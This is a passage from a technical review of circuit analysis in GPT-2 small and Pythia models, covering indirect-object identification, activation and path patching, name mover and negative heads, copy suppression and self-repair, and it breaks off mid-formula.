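# What behaviour predicted and what circuit analysis found: indirect objects, greater-than and induction in language models

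## Background: models, circuits and the three tasks

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research in which researchers examine and alter the numbers inside a neural network to explain how it turns its input into its output. An older method, which takes less work, is to vary the input and watch the output. Whatever researchers can learn from inputs and outputs alone is called behavioural evidence. They often combine the two methods when a model gets a small task right and its behaviour suggests a procedure, by looking inside the model to check whether it uses that procedure.

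Three studies of small language models became reference points for circuit analysis. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how a model picks the right name to end a sentence. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) explained how the same model completes a range of years. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied how models continue text that repeats itself. It built on an earlier analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

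### Inside a small language model

A language model reads a text and predicts what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in that vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between logits, and a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable. Training lowers the model's loss, which for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was 1%.

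The first two studies concern GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, according to NVIDIA's *GPT-2* documentation. Each of its twelve layers has one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) and twelve attention heads, for a total of 144 heads.

These components communicate through a running sum. Every token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues treat this sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. For GPT-2 small, the final vector at a position is

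$$h_{12} = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{12}\left(a_k + m_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector, $a_k$ is the combined output of the twelve heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP. The model computes its logits from this final vector. Apart from a rescaling step, the computation is linear, so a researcher can ask how much any one head or MLP contributed directly to the score of "Mary".

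An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. From the vectors it reads, it computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position up to and including the current one. The query encodes what sort of token would be relevant, each key encodes what kind of information its position holds, and each value is the information to be moved. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position, and the weights add up to one. The head averages the values using these weights, applies one more linear step, and adds the result to the current position's sum. If nearly all the weight at the end of a sentence falls on "Mary", the head adds information from the position of "Mary" to the sum at the end. Later heads read sums that already contain the outputs of earlier heads, so an earlier head can influence where a later one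 attends or what it copies.

An MLP transforms the vector at a single position. It can combine or convert information already in that vector, but it cannot bring in information from other positions, such as a name or a year earlier in the text.

### The three tasks

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The recipient's name is labelled IO, and the two mentions of the giver's name are labelled S1 and S2. The usual measure is the logit difference, the recipient's logit minus the giver's, which is positive when the model ranks the correct name higher.

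In the greater-than task, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits a year such as 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so the completion is one two-digit token. YY denotes the last two digits of the start year, here 32, and any completion above YY is valid. Because many completions are valid, Hanna and colleagues compared the total probability of the valid years with that of the invalid ones.

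The third task is to continue a repetition. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the expected continuation is "sat on the mat". The repeated text can also be part of a word. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of GPT-2 continuing the token "N". Given only that token, the model spreads probability over common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". If "Nathan" has appeared earlier in the prompt, it gives "athan" a much higher probability. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it.

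### Circuits and the experiments that test them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, researchers claim, carries out a given task. To support the claim they have to intervene. The basic intervention is patching, which replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. Here is a small case with one attention head and two prompts that differ only in which name is repeated:

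1. Run prompt B, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and save the head's output at the last token. The right answer here is "John".
2. Run prompt A, which has "John gave a drink to" and calls for "Mary", but overwrite that head's output at the last token with the saved one. Everything after the head runs as normal.
3. Compare the logits with those of an untouched run of prompt A.

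Suppose Mary's logit minus John's is 3 on prompt A and −3 on prompt B, and that the patched run gives 1. The swap has lowered the difference by 2, and the gap between the two prompts is 6. Dividing by that gap, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends, is a common way to make such scores comparable. Here it gives the head an effect of one third. Real experiments take the same form, but they usually average over many pairs of prompts and patch every head in turn.

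A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Both prompts above contain a repeated name. A head that detected only that some name had occurred twice would give the same output on both, so swapping that output would change nothing. To find such a head, a researcher needs a prompt with no repeated name, for example one in which Alice gives the drink. Much of the skill in patching is in choosing good contrast prompts, which match the originals except for one changed property.

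The direction of the swap also matters. Inserting activity from a contrast prompt into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Inserting activity from the original run into the contrast run tests whether the component is enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can disagree, using an example in which two components feed a third. If the third needs both inputs, breaking either one disrupts the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either input is enough, breaking one has no visible effect because the other still works, so an important component can appear unimportant.

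An ordinary patch also changes everything downstream of the patched component, so it cannot show which route the effect took. For instance, the second-to-last MLP in GPT-2 small could influence the predicted year directly or through the last MLP. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended to arbitrary sets of routes, patches only chosen connections. Hanna and colleagues ran a second prompt with the start year changed to 1701. They could then feed the second-to-last MLP's output from that run to the logits alone, while the last MLP still received the output from the original run. If this makes invalid years more probable, the direct connection matters.

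A knockout switches a component off. Setting its output to zero is crude, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the component's average output. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced the output with its average over reference prompts that had the same grammar as the IOI prompts but used three unrelated names. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have been a poor choice, because every one contains a repeated name and the average would still reflect the repetition.

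A researcher can use knockouts to test a whole circuit, either by switching off everything outside it and measuring how much of the performance survives, or by switching off the circuit and checking whether the rest of the network can still do the task. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Any such figure is specific to the prompts used. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour as input–output pairs on a stated dataset, since the same part of a network may do something different on other text.

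### What behaviour leaves open

Circuit analysis is needed because good behaviour, even on many prompts, does not identify the procedure behind it. For example, one rule for the IOI task is to output the name that occurs only once, and another is to output the name that differs from the last one mentioned. Both give "Mary" on the example prompt, and they still agree if the names change or if John comes before Mary in the opening clause. Ten thousand more prompts with the same structure would not distinguish them. A prompt with a different structure can, such as "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". The second rule still gives "Mary", but the first gives no answer because both names occur twice.

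A model's response to a new prompt can eliminate a rule that might have explained its behaviour, but other rules always remain. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) notes that, for any finite set of inputs, infinitely many algorithms agree with a given one on all of them. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) calls systems that compute the same input–output function "weakly equivalent", and weak equivalence does not determine which process each system uses.

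Trained networks also differ in this way, so the problem isn't limited to contrived algorithms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that shared one training recipe and differed from each other only in their random starting point. All six got between 98.9% and 99.8% of IOI prompts right. The researchers then swapped heads at the last token between prompts with different repeated names, much as in the case above, and looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch to the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of the others needed two. The accuracy scores did not reveal this difference. At a 95% threshold, the five models no longer all needed the same number of heads. These counts shift with the threshold and cover only the heads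 that deliver the answer at the last token, so they are much smaller than a full circuit for the task.

Examining a system's internals can settle questions that its behaviour cannot. He and his colleagues also built two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs had exactly the same probabilities at the moment of response. No number of input–output trials at that moment could distinguish them, but recording a single interior unit gave odds of 20 to 1 for one network over the other in about 17 trials.

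But internal evidence is also ambiguous. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions such as "exactly one of the two inputs is true" and enumerated the possible explanations. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could often be interpreted in several ways. More than one algorithm passed a strict test in which the researchers changed the algorithm's intermediate values and the matching activity in the network together. Nobody can enumerate the explanations for GPT-2 small in this way, so it is hard to say how much of this ambiguity applies there. The results do suggest treating a circuit that passes its tests as one of possibly several candidate explanations.

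### Predicting in both directions

Behaviour and internals can each be used to predict the other. If a model's output depends on some information, something inside the model must carry it. For example, if changing 1732 to 1757 changes which end years a model favours, information about the start year's last two digits (YY) must reach the last position. At least one attention head must bring it there, because MLPs cannot move information between positions and the architecture offers no other route. But this argument doesn't show which heads are involved, what form the information takes, or which component does the comparing.

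One can also argue in the opposite direction, using a circuit to predict behaviour that no one has yet observed. If GPT-2 small distinguishes the giver from the recipient by detecting the repeated name, it should do worse on prompts where both names are repeated. This is a harder test of an explanation, because a circuit that fits the prompts used to find it may not fit any others.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish between locating a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting with a candidate algorithm and searching the network for it. The three studies fit that division only loosely. Hanna and colleagues first measured GPT-2 small's answers to year prompts, then searched for the components that produced them and worked out what each one did. Wang and colleagues started with a three-step rule that would suffice for the IOI task, and matched classes of heads to its steps as they traced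 the computation back from the logits. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by analysing two-layer models without MLPs, and Olsson and colleagues later defined these heads by what they do on repeated sequences of random tokens.

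## The indirect-object prompts and the rule they suggested

When Wang and colleagues began the indirect-object study at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, most circuit analysis concerned toy models trained for a single purpose. They wanted to explain a behaviour of a real language model, and they looked for one that was clear-cut and algorithmic. A task with discrete steps seemed more likely to produce discrete parts in the network, and to depend on one circuit rather than a loose collection of them. The team called this approach "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. They acknowledged that a task chosen this way is probably easier to explain than most of what a language model does.

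Before the paper appeared, Redwood described what it was looking for in a public request for more behaviours, *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*. A good task had to occur in ordinary training text and be solvable by a simple heuristic that GPT-2 small implemented. Writing acronyms was close to ideal. After "Big Government Agency (" the model continues with "BGA", and a search pattern can find every such place in the training data. IOI was less suitable because its instances are harder to find automatically.

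The request set a low bar for "implements", though. The model's output only had to correlate with the heuristic's answer, which did not have to be the model's top choice. A task could therefore qualify even if no one had shown that the model used that heuristic rather than another that gives the same answers.

### The prompts and the baseline scores

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates. One is "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave a OBJECT to", where B is the giver and A the recipient. In two of the templates, B and A have a long argument, and afterwards B says something to A rather than giving A an object. The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a hand-made list of 20 common words.

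Every word inserted into the templates was a single token, so positions aligned across prompts from the same template. The second mention of the giver, for instance, always fell at the same position, and the researchers could average the model's activity position by position. The study therefore does not cover names that GPT-2 splits into several tokens.

Each template came in two name orders. In the "ABBA" order the recipient comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the "BABA" order the giver comes first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary" in both.

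Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56. It ranked the recipient's name above the giver's 99.3% of the time and gave the recipient's name an average probability of 49%.

These numbers are consistent. A logit difference of 3.56 means that the recipient is about 35 times as probable as the giver. If the recipient has a probability of 49%, the giver has between 1% and 2%, and nearly half of the probability goes to other tokens. So the model is very good at choosing between Mary and John, but has a much weaker preference for continuing with a name.

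### One rule among several

Wang and colleagues then stated a rule that a person could follow:

1. List all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They wrote that this algorithm "suffices to perform this task". This is a claim about the task, so one can check it without running a model. They did not derive it from a separate behavioural study that varied the prompts to find out which of several rules GPT-2's answers follow. Their evidence for the further claim, that GPT-2 small actually works this way, was the circuit.

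The introduction to the same paper gives a different rule, which is to predict whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. In all 15 templates, the subject of the last clause is also the name that occurs twice, so the baseline scores could not distinguish between the two rules.

The table below compares these two rules with a cruder one, which is to output whichever name came first. The wording of the prompts is illustrative.

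| Prompt | First name mentioned | Name that occurs once | Name that is not the last subject | Use in the 2022 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient first: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Mary | Mary | Mary | Baseline, before the circuit |
| Giver first: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | John | Mary | Mary | Baseline, before the circuit |
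| Giver three times: "Mary and John went to the store. John was tired. John gave a drink to" | Mary | Mary | Mary | Control, after the circuit |
| Recipient repeated: "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to" | Mary | No name left | Mary | Adversarial test, after the circuit |
| Three different names: "When Mary and John went to the store, Alice gave a drink to" | Mary | Mary, John or Alice | Mary or John | Replacement activity for patching and knockouts |

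The second row rules out the crude rule. A model that always chose the first name would get every giver-first prompt wrong, which is inconsistent with a 99.3% success rate over both orders. This is the only real distinction between rules that can be drawn from the baseline, and it was possible because the prompts included both name orders.

Only the last two rows separate the two remaining rules. After finding the circuit, Wang and colleagues tried prompts that repeated the recipient's name. The model's performance fell but did not collapse, which neither rule predicts exactly. They said that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, given enough effort.

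The team had prompts like those in the three-name row from the start, but used them only as a source of replacement activity. When Alice is the giver, the once-only rule allows all three names, including Alice, while the last-subject rule excludes her. Comparing Alice's logit with the other two could have given some evidence about which rule the model is closer to.

Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the study, later advised newcomers to the field to spend some time testing how far a behaviour extends and which features of the prompt bring it out before asking how the model produces it. Variengien also distinguished the pattern in human writing from the model's approximation to it. For IOI, the pattern is that the recipient is usually some plausible person from the context, while GPT-2 small's approximation is roughly to look for names that have not been duplicated. The approximation is right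 often enough to lower the model's loss in training, but there is no reason to expect it to match the pattern everywhere.

The same advice covers the choice of task. A model has limited capacity, and training should favour patterns common in the training text. For some patterns the best it can do is memorise, as with "Obama" after "Barack". For others, such as choosing between "is" and "was", it has to combine many weak clues. IOI lies in between, since a short procedure that finds the answer in the context does much better than memorised statistics. Variengien recommended looking for tasks like IOI, on the grounds that a simple algorithm is easier to recognise inside a network than a collection of statistical associations. In practice, researchers have to guess where a task falls, because they usually can't measure how much accuracy a model would gain from a more complicated procedure.

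### What the averages hid

A success rate of 99.3% leaves about 700 failures in 100,000 prompts, and it matters whether they occur at random. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (ronakrm, 2024) tested every combination of names, places and objects in the original giver-first templates, about 9 million prompts, rather than a sample. GPT-2 small ranked the giver above the recipient in about 125,000 of them (1.348%). That is nearly twice the failure rate in the 2022 sample, although the 2022 figure covers both name orders and the 2024 figure covers only giver-first prompts.

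The failures were concentrated in certain combinations of names. When Lisa was the giver and Katie the recipient, the mean logit difference was 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1.19. If the scores are spread roughly evenly around that mean, the model picks the wrong name on nearly half of those prompts. With Lisa still the giver, the means for Alicia, Michelle, Samantha and Lindsay as recipients were also low, between 0.20 and 0.28. Even with the other recipients, Lisa's prompts averaged only about 1.8, half the figure Wang and colleagues reported for the whole task.

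Some of the failures must involve givers other than Lisa, however. With 100 names used equally often, Lisa is the giver in about 1% of the prompts, so even failing on all of them would not account for the full 1.348% failure rate.

ronakrm also ran two larger models from the same family. GPT-2 medium failed on 0.044% of the prompts and GPT-2 large on 0.064%, and a quick search turned up no comparable pattern in either.

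None of the three rules in the table predicts this. Each treats names as interchangeable, so "Lisa" and "Katie" should be as easy as "John" and "Mary". The failures depend on the particular names, so the rule alone can't explain them.

The published circuit has the same gap. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected prompts on which GPT-2 small chose the wrong name (225 in one set of 26,000, or 0.9%) and tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes. With everything outside the circuit held at its average activity, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right. It reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors and gave the correct name in the rest. Yet the circuit scored 0.956 on a normalised version of the average logit difference, where 1 means a perfect match with the model.

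A peer reviewer of the 2022 paper had anticipated a version of this problem and objected to comparing the circuit with the model by their average logit differences. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 2, and the circuit's are 2 and 5. Both average 3.5, so the circuit appears to match the model perfectly, although it is off by 3 on each prompt. Averaging the absolute gap on each prompt would show the mismatch, and the IOI circuit does not score well on that measure.

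Pooling the templates can also hide differences between them. In the original study, the logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40%. The team could not explain this spread but suspected that the model uses a slightly different circuit for each template. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) supports that suspicion. It traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that a model answered correctly, across both name orders and 15 surface wordings. The circuits varied a good deal between prompts but fell into coherent clusters.

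*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) draws a bleaker conclusion from similar variation, that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach because one can always write another template. For IOI this seems too pessimistic, or at least premature, because many of the same internal signals also recurred across templates in the prompt-by-prompt traces. It is safer to read the 2022 circuit as a description of what 15 templates have in common, from which single prompts may differ.

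### What counts as a right answer

The peer reviewers also objected to the definition of the task. The paper introduced IOI with the statement that sentences like the Mary and John example should be completed with "Mary". Read literally, this means that "Mary" should be the model's next word. But the main score measures only whether "Mary" has a higher logit than "John", and a model can meet that condition while giving some third word a higher logit than both. An early draft did not make this difference clear, and it was clarified only after a reviewer persisted.

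If a model gives "the" a probability of 50%, "Mary" 30% and "John" 1%, the logit difference between the names is 3.4, close to the average in the original study. The prompt counts as a success by that measure, but as a failure if the test is whether "Mary" is the model's most likely token.

Two experiments from May 2026 show how much results can differ. Like the original study, *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compared the two names' logits. GPT-2 small gave the recipient's name the higher logit on every prompt in a test batch, by 3.73 on average. The prompts used only 16 names. A perfect score on a modest batch can also miss rare failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, a random set of 100 prompts will contain no failures about 37% of the time.

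In the other experiment, an audit of 300 prompts, GPT-2 small's accuracy was 79.7%. The audit recorded the model's greedy prediction, the token with the highest probability in the whole vocabulary, so a prompt counted as wrong if any token other than the recipient's name ranked first. The two experiments used different prompts as well as different scoring methods, so the gap between 100% and 79.7% doesn't measure the effect of scoring alone.

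Most of the audit's failures came from one of its eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts where the object was "the keys", but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with other objects, an accuracy of 92.5%. This is plausibly because "the keys to" so often continues with "the", as in "the keys to the house". If so, the "keys" prompts show little about whether the model can tell the giver from the recipient. They do show that the choice of object, which the IOI literature had treated as filler, can determine whether the model passes under one scoring method.

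The audit looked for what differs inside the model when it fails. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activity down into thousands of candidate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labelled "cryptographic keys" and was almost inactive unless the prompt mentioned the keys. Switching it off did not improve accuracy on the keys prompts, which went from 6.7% to 4.4%, even though the pattern had suggested that the feature was a cause of failure.

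The audit then repeated the whole procedure with other random seeds. Over five runs, the failure rate on the keys prompts stayed between 75% and 93%. The "cryptographic keys" feature ranked first in only one of them.

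## Heads that copy the name, oppose it or step in as backups

The last step of the three-step rule is to output the name that remains. Attention heads must bring that name to the last token, because only they move information between positions. In the simplest arrangement, one head would attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy it. The model could also use dozens of heads, or relay the name through the words in between, and its answers would be the same.

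### The heads that copy

Wang and colleagues looked for copying heads by path patching from each head's output at the last token to the logits, with replacement activity from the three-name prompts. The patched route could pass through later MLPs but not through other attention heads, so the experiment measured what each head itself wrote towards the answer. Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero.)

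A head could raise the score of "Mary" without copying the name, but other evidence suggests that these three heads do copy it. On average they give the recipient's name 0.59 of their attention, compared with about 0.07 if attention were spread evenly over the 14 tokens of the example prompt. Across 500 prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it wrote in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This was true of both the giver's and the recipient's names, so the heads seem to copy whichever name they attend to.

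Wang and colleagues then tested copying more directly. They took the model's vector at the position of a name, just after the first MLP, and applied a head's weights to it as if the head attended only to that position. They converted the result to logits and checked whether the same name was among the top five tokens. The share of names that pass is the head's copy score. All three heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

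The copy score is the best evidence of the three, because it depends on what a head's weights would do with a name and not on where the head attends in IOI prompts. Together, the tests confirm the prediction that something copies the name to the end of the sentence. They also show that most of the direct copying comes from three heads in two neighbouring layers, which could not be inferred from the behaviour alone. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads. The term is accurate, but moving a name is different from choosing it, and other heads steer the name movers towards "Mary".

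### Two heads that push the right name down

In the same experiment, patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, so on a normal run they lower it. The rule did not account for such heads. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the heads' output and recomputed the copy score, it was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They called these heads negative name movers.

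No set of correct answers could have revealed the opposing heads, because each logit is a sum of contributions from many parts of the model. Suppose the copying heads raise the logit for "Mary" by 5 relative to "John", and the opposing heads lower it by 2. The model then prefers "Mary" by 3, as it would if the copying heads added only 3 and no heads opposed them. Changing the prompt changes the total, but the output still doesn't show how much each head contributed.

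Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads help the model hedge. The loss function makes this plausible. If a model raises its probability for a name from 90% to 99% and is right, its loss falls by only 0.1. If it is wrong, and all the remaining probability was on the true next token, its loss rises by 2.3. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the model is wrong less than about 4% of the time. This shows why a head might learn to oppose the others, but not that 10.7 and 11.10 learned to do so for that reason.

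To find out what such a head is for, one has to look beyond IOI prompts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They found one main job, which they described in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
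2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

McDougall and colleagues checked the second and third steps against the head's weights. For 95.72% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, a prediction of that token made the head match the same token more strongly than any other. For 84.70%, attending to the token put it among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. When they removed everything the head does apart from copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its original effect, measured by how far the model's probabilities moved. They could not say exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much, so their account covers its main function but not all of its behaviour.

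The result helps explain what head 10.7 does in IOI. Name movers 9.6 and 9.9 predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the prompt, and one layer later head 10.7 suppresses it like any other predicted repeat. (Name mover 10.0 is in the same layer as 10.7, so 10.7 cannot read its output.) Suppressing such repeats usually lowers the model's loss, but in IOI the copied name is the correct answer, so the head works against it. The effect isn't usually large enough to change the model's top prediction.

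### Why suppression might develop

McDougall and colleagues found some support for hedging. When they removed head 10.7's direct effect on the logits, the model went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But they warned that the head's effect on confidence could be a by-product of correcting earlier heads, which may learn that a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again and copy it too freely. The head might also compensate for GPT-2's use of one matrix both to encode tokens and to score them, which tends to make the model predict the current token again. This compensation can't be the whole explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

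One way to compare these ideas is to check whether copying develops before suppression. This can be done with the Pythia models because their developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that early in training these models go through a phase of preferring the wrong name. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the recipient over the giver on only 31.7% of IOI prompts, although its loss on ordinary text was still falling.

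Dahiya and Blondin traced part of this error to heads that copied the repeated name. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name improved the logit difference by 0.80. At that point in training, the head that most suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave less than 1% of its attention to that name's second mention. Transplanting that head's final weights into early checkpoints of three Pythia models recovered 35–68% of the logit difference's total improvement over training.

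So copying came first and suppression followed, as the theory of overeager copying predicts, but this timing doesn't show why training favoured the suppressing head. Unlike GPT-2's negative name movers, the Pythia head lowers the prediction of the giver's name and so helps the model answer correctly. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had noticed the same reversal in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). In Pythia, both names are already strongly predicted by the time the suppressing heads act, and these heads mainly suppress the one that occurs more often. Whether copy suppression helps or hurts on IOI therefore depends on what the earlier layers have predicted.

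Even the hedging account does not explain every case. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a similar head in a toy model that sorts lists. It works in parallel with the copying head and cannot read that head's output, so it can't be correcting a particular mistake. It also makes the model slightly more confident, whereas hedging would make it less so. Similar heads may therefore have formed for different reasons.

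A negative sign is easy to overinterpret. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that thousands of components push down any given token in every context, and that a random token receives about as much downward as upward push. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are notable because their opposition is large and aimed at the name they attend to. Opposition between whole layers is common too. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) finds that each layer partly reverses the previous layer's output in five of seven model families. GPT-2 is one of the two exceptions, so that pattern does not explain its negative heads.

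### Removing the copying heads

Wang and colleagues found three heads that copy the name, then knocked out all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, whereas the model should have failed if these heads had done nearly all the copying.

When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers and repeated the path patching, the negative heads opposed the recipient's name less, and head 10.7 now slightly favoured it. Several heads that had contributed little before became the main contributors. They selected eight of these and called them backup name mover heads. The number depended on their 2% cutoff for effect size and on their leaving out heads already assigned to another group.

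Before the knockout, only four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resembled the name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both. Head 11.2 attended more to the giver's first mention, and 9.7 attended to the second.

Correct answers could not have revealed this arrangement either, because no ordinary prompt switches off three chosen heads and leaves the rest of the network alone. Input–output tests therefore only show how the model behaves with its name movers working. Knocking out heads inside the model can also give misleading results.

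The drop that a knockout causes is what remains after later components have changed their own outputs in response. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation, which researchers call self-repair, as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect on that logit. If a head was adding 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the final logit would conclude that the head contributed 0.2.

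In IOI, the name movers can appear dispensable when the backups compensate for them, and the backups can appear idle when the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each group masks the other's contribution. On the paper's prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28 from a starting value of 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

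Gong and colleagues used this interaction to search for backups. They knocked out each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect had grown. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 66.5%. Some of this gap is expected, because Wang and colleagues had identified the eight backups by removing the name movers. When other sets of three heads were removed instead, chosen to do similar damage, the figure fell from 94.1% to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on the amount of damage.

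Rushing and Nanda were less worried about what self-repair means for circuit discovery. They ablated single heads in several models on ordinary text and found that repair was usually incomplete and so noisy that it sometimes exceeded the original effect. Since a few heads matter far more than the rest, an important head should usually still stand out after partial repair. This argument is reasonable if a researcher only needs to know whether a head belongs in a circuit, but it is weaker in cases like IOI, where the repair was nearly complete.

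### Where the compensation comes from

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model trained this way might learn to keep backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without any dropout. When they removed one attention layer, a later one still increased its contribution to the model's top answer. Self-repair can evidently arise without dropout, though dropout may strengthen it in GPT-2.

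The negative heads explain part of the self-repair in IOI. Once the name movers stop predicting "Mary", heads 10.7 and 11.10 have less to suppress, and their weaker suppression partly makes up for the lost copying. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair among later heads to these two. This doesn't require any backup component to activate, because the negative heads follow the same rule as before.

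McDougall and colleagues found that a backup head attends less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, whereas a negative head attends more. When the name movers are removed, the backups attend more to the name and copy it. It is less clear how they detect that a name has been copied. Most of them changed little when only the obvious signal, the part of the name movers' output that raises the recipient's logit, was removed from their input.

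Rushing and Nanda found two further sources of self-repair in other models. One is LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the final sum by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the sum smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the rescaling enlarges everything by 2%. That adds 0.3, which offsets more than half the loss from removing a head that had contributed 0.5. On the tokens where a head mattered most, LayerNorm offset around 30% of the head's direct effect on average, though they treated this figure as a rough guide.

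LayerNorm should matter much less for IOI, where the score is a difference between two logits. Increasing a difference of 3.56 by 2% adds only 0.07. LayerNorm's rescaling would have to be much larger to account for most of the difference that remained after the knockout.

The other source is a small number of MLP neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by only 0.3. Copy suppression follows the same logic. The neurons varied from prompt to prompt.

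Backup behaviour does not require dedicated backup heads, and Rushing and Nanda reported evidence that the IOI backups are not dedicated to that role. On more general text, these heads sometimes move names even when the model is intact. They also begin to do so on IOI prompts when they receive the input that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggested that many heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the first to respond makes the others less likely to act. They connected this with the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer refines a provisional version of the final prediction. They also noted evidence against the hypothesis as a general account, including an informal observation that other components do not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads.

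Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, went further and argued that self-repair is not a reaction to damage at all. A knockout compares only two states, with the component and without it, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on from one that was responding all along. They weakened a component's signal by degrees instead. In their notation, a later component's contribution to the answer is

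$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

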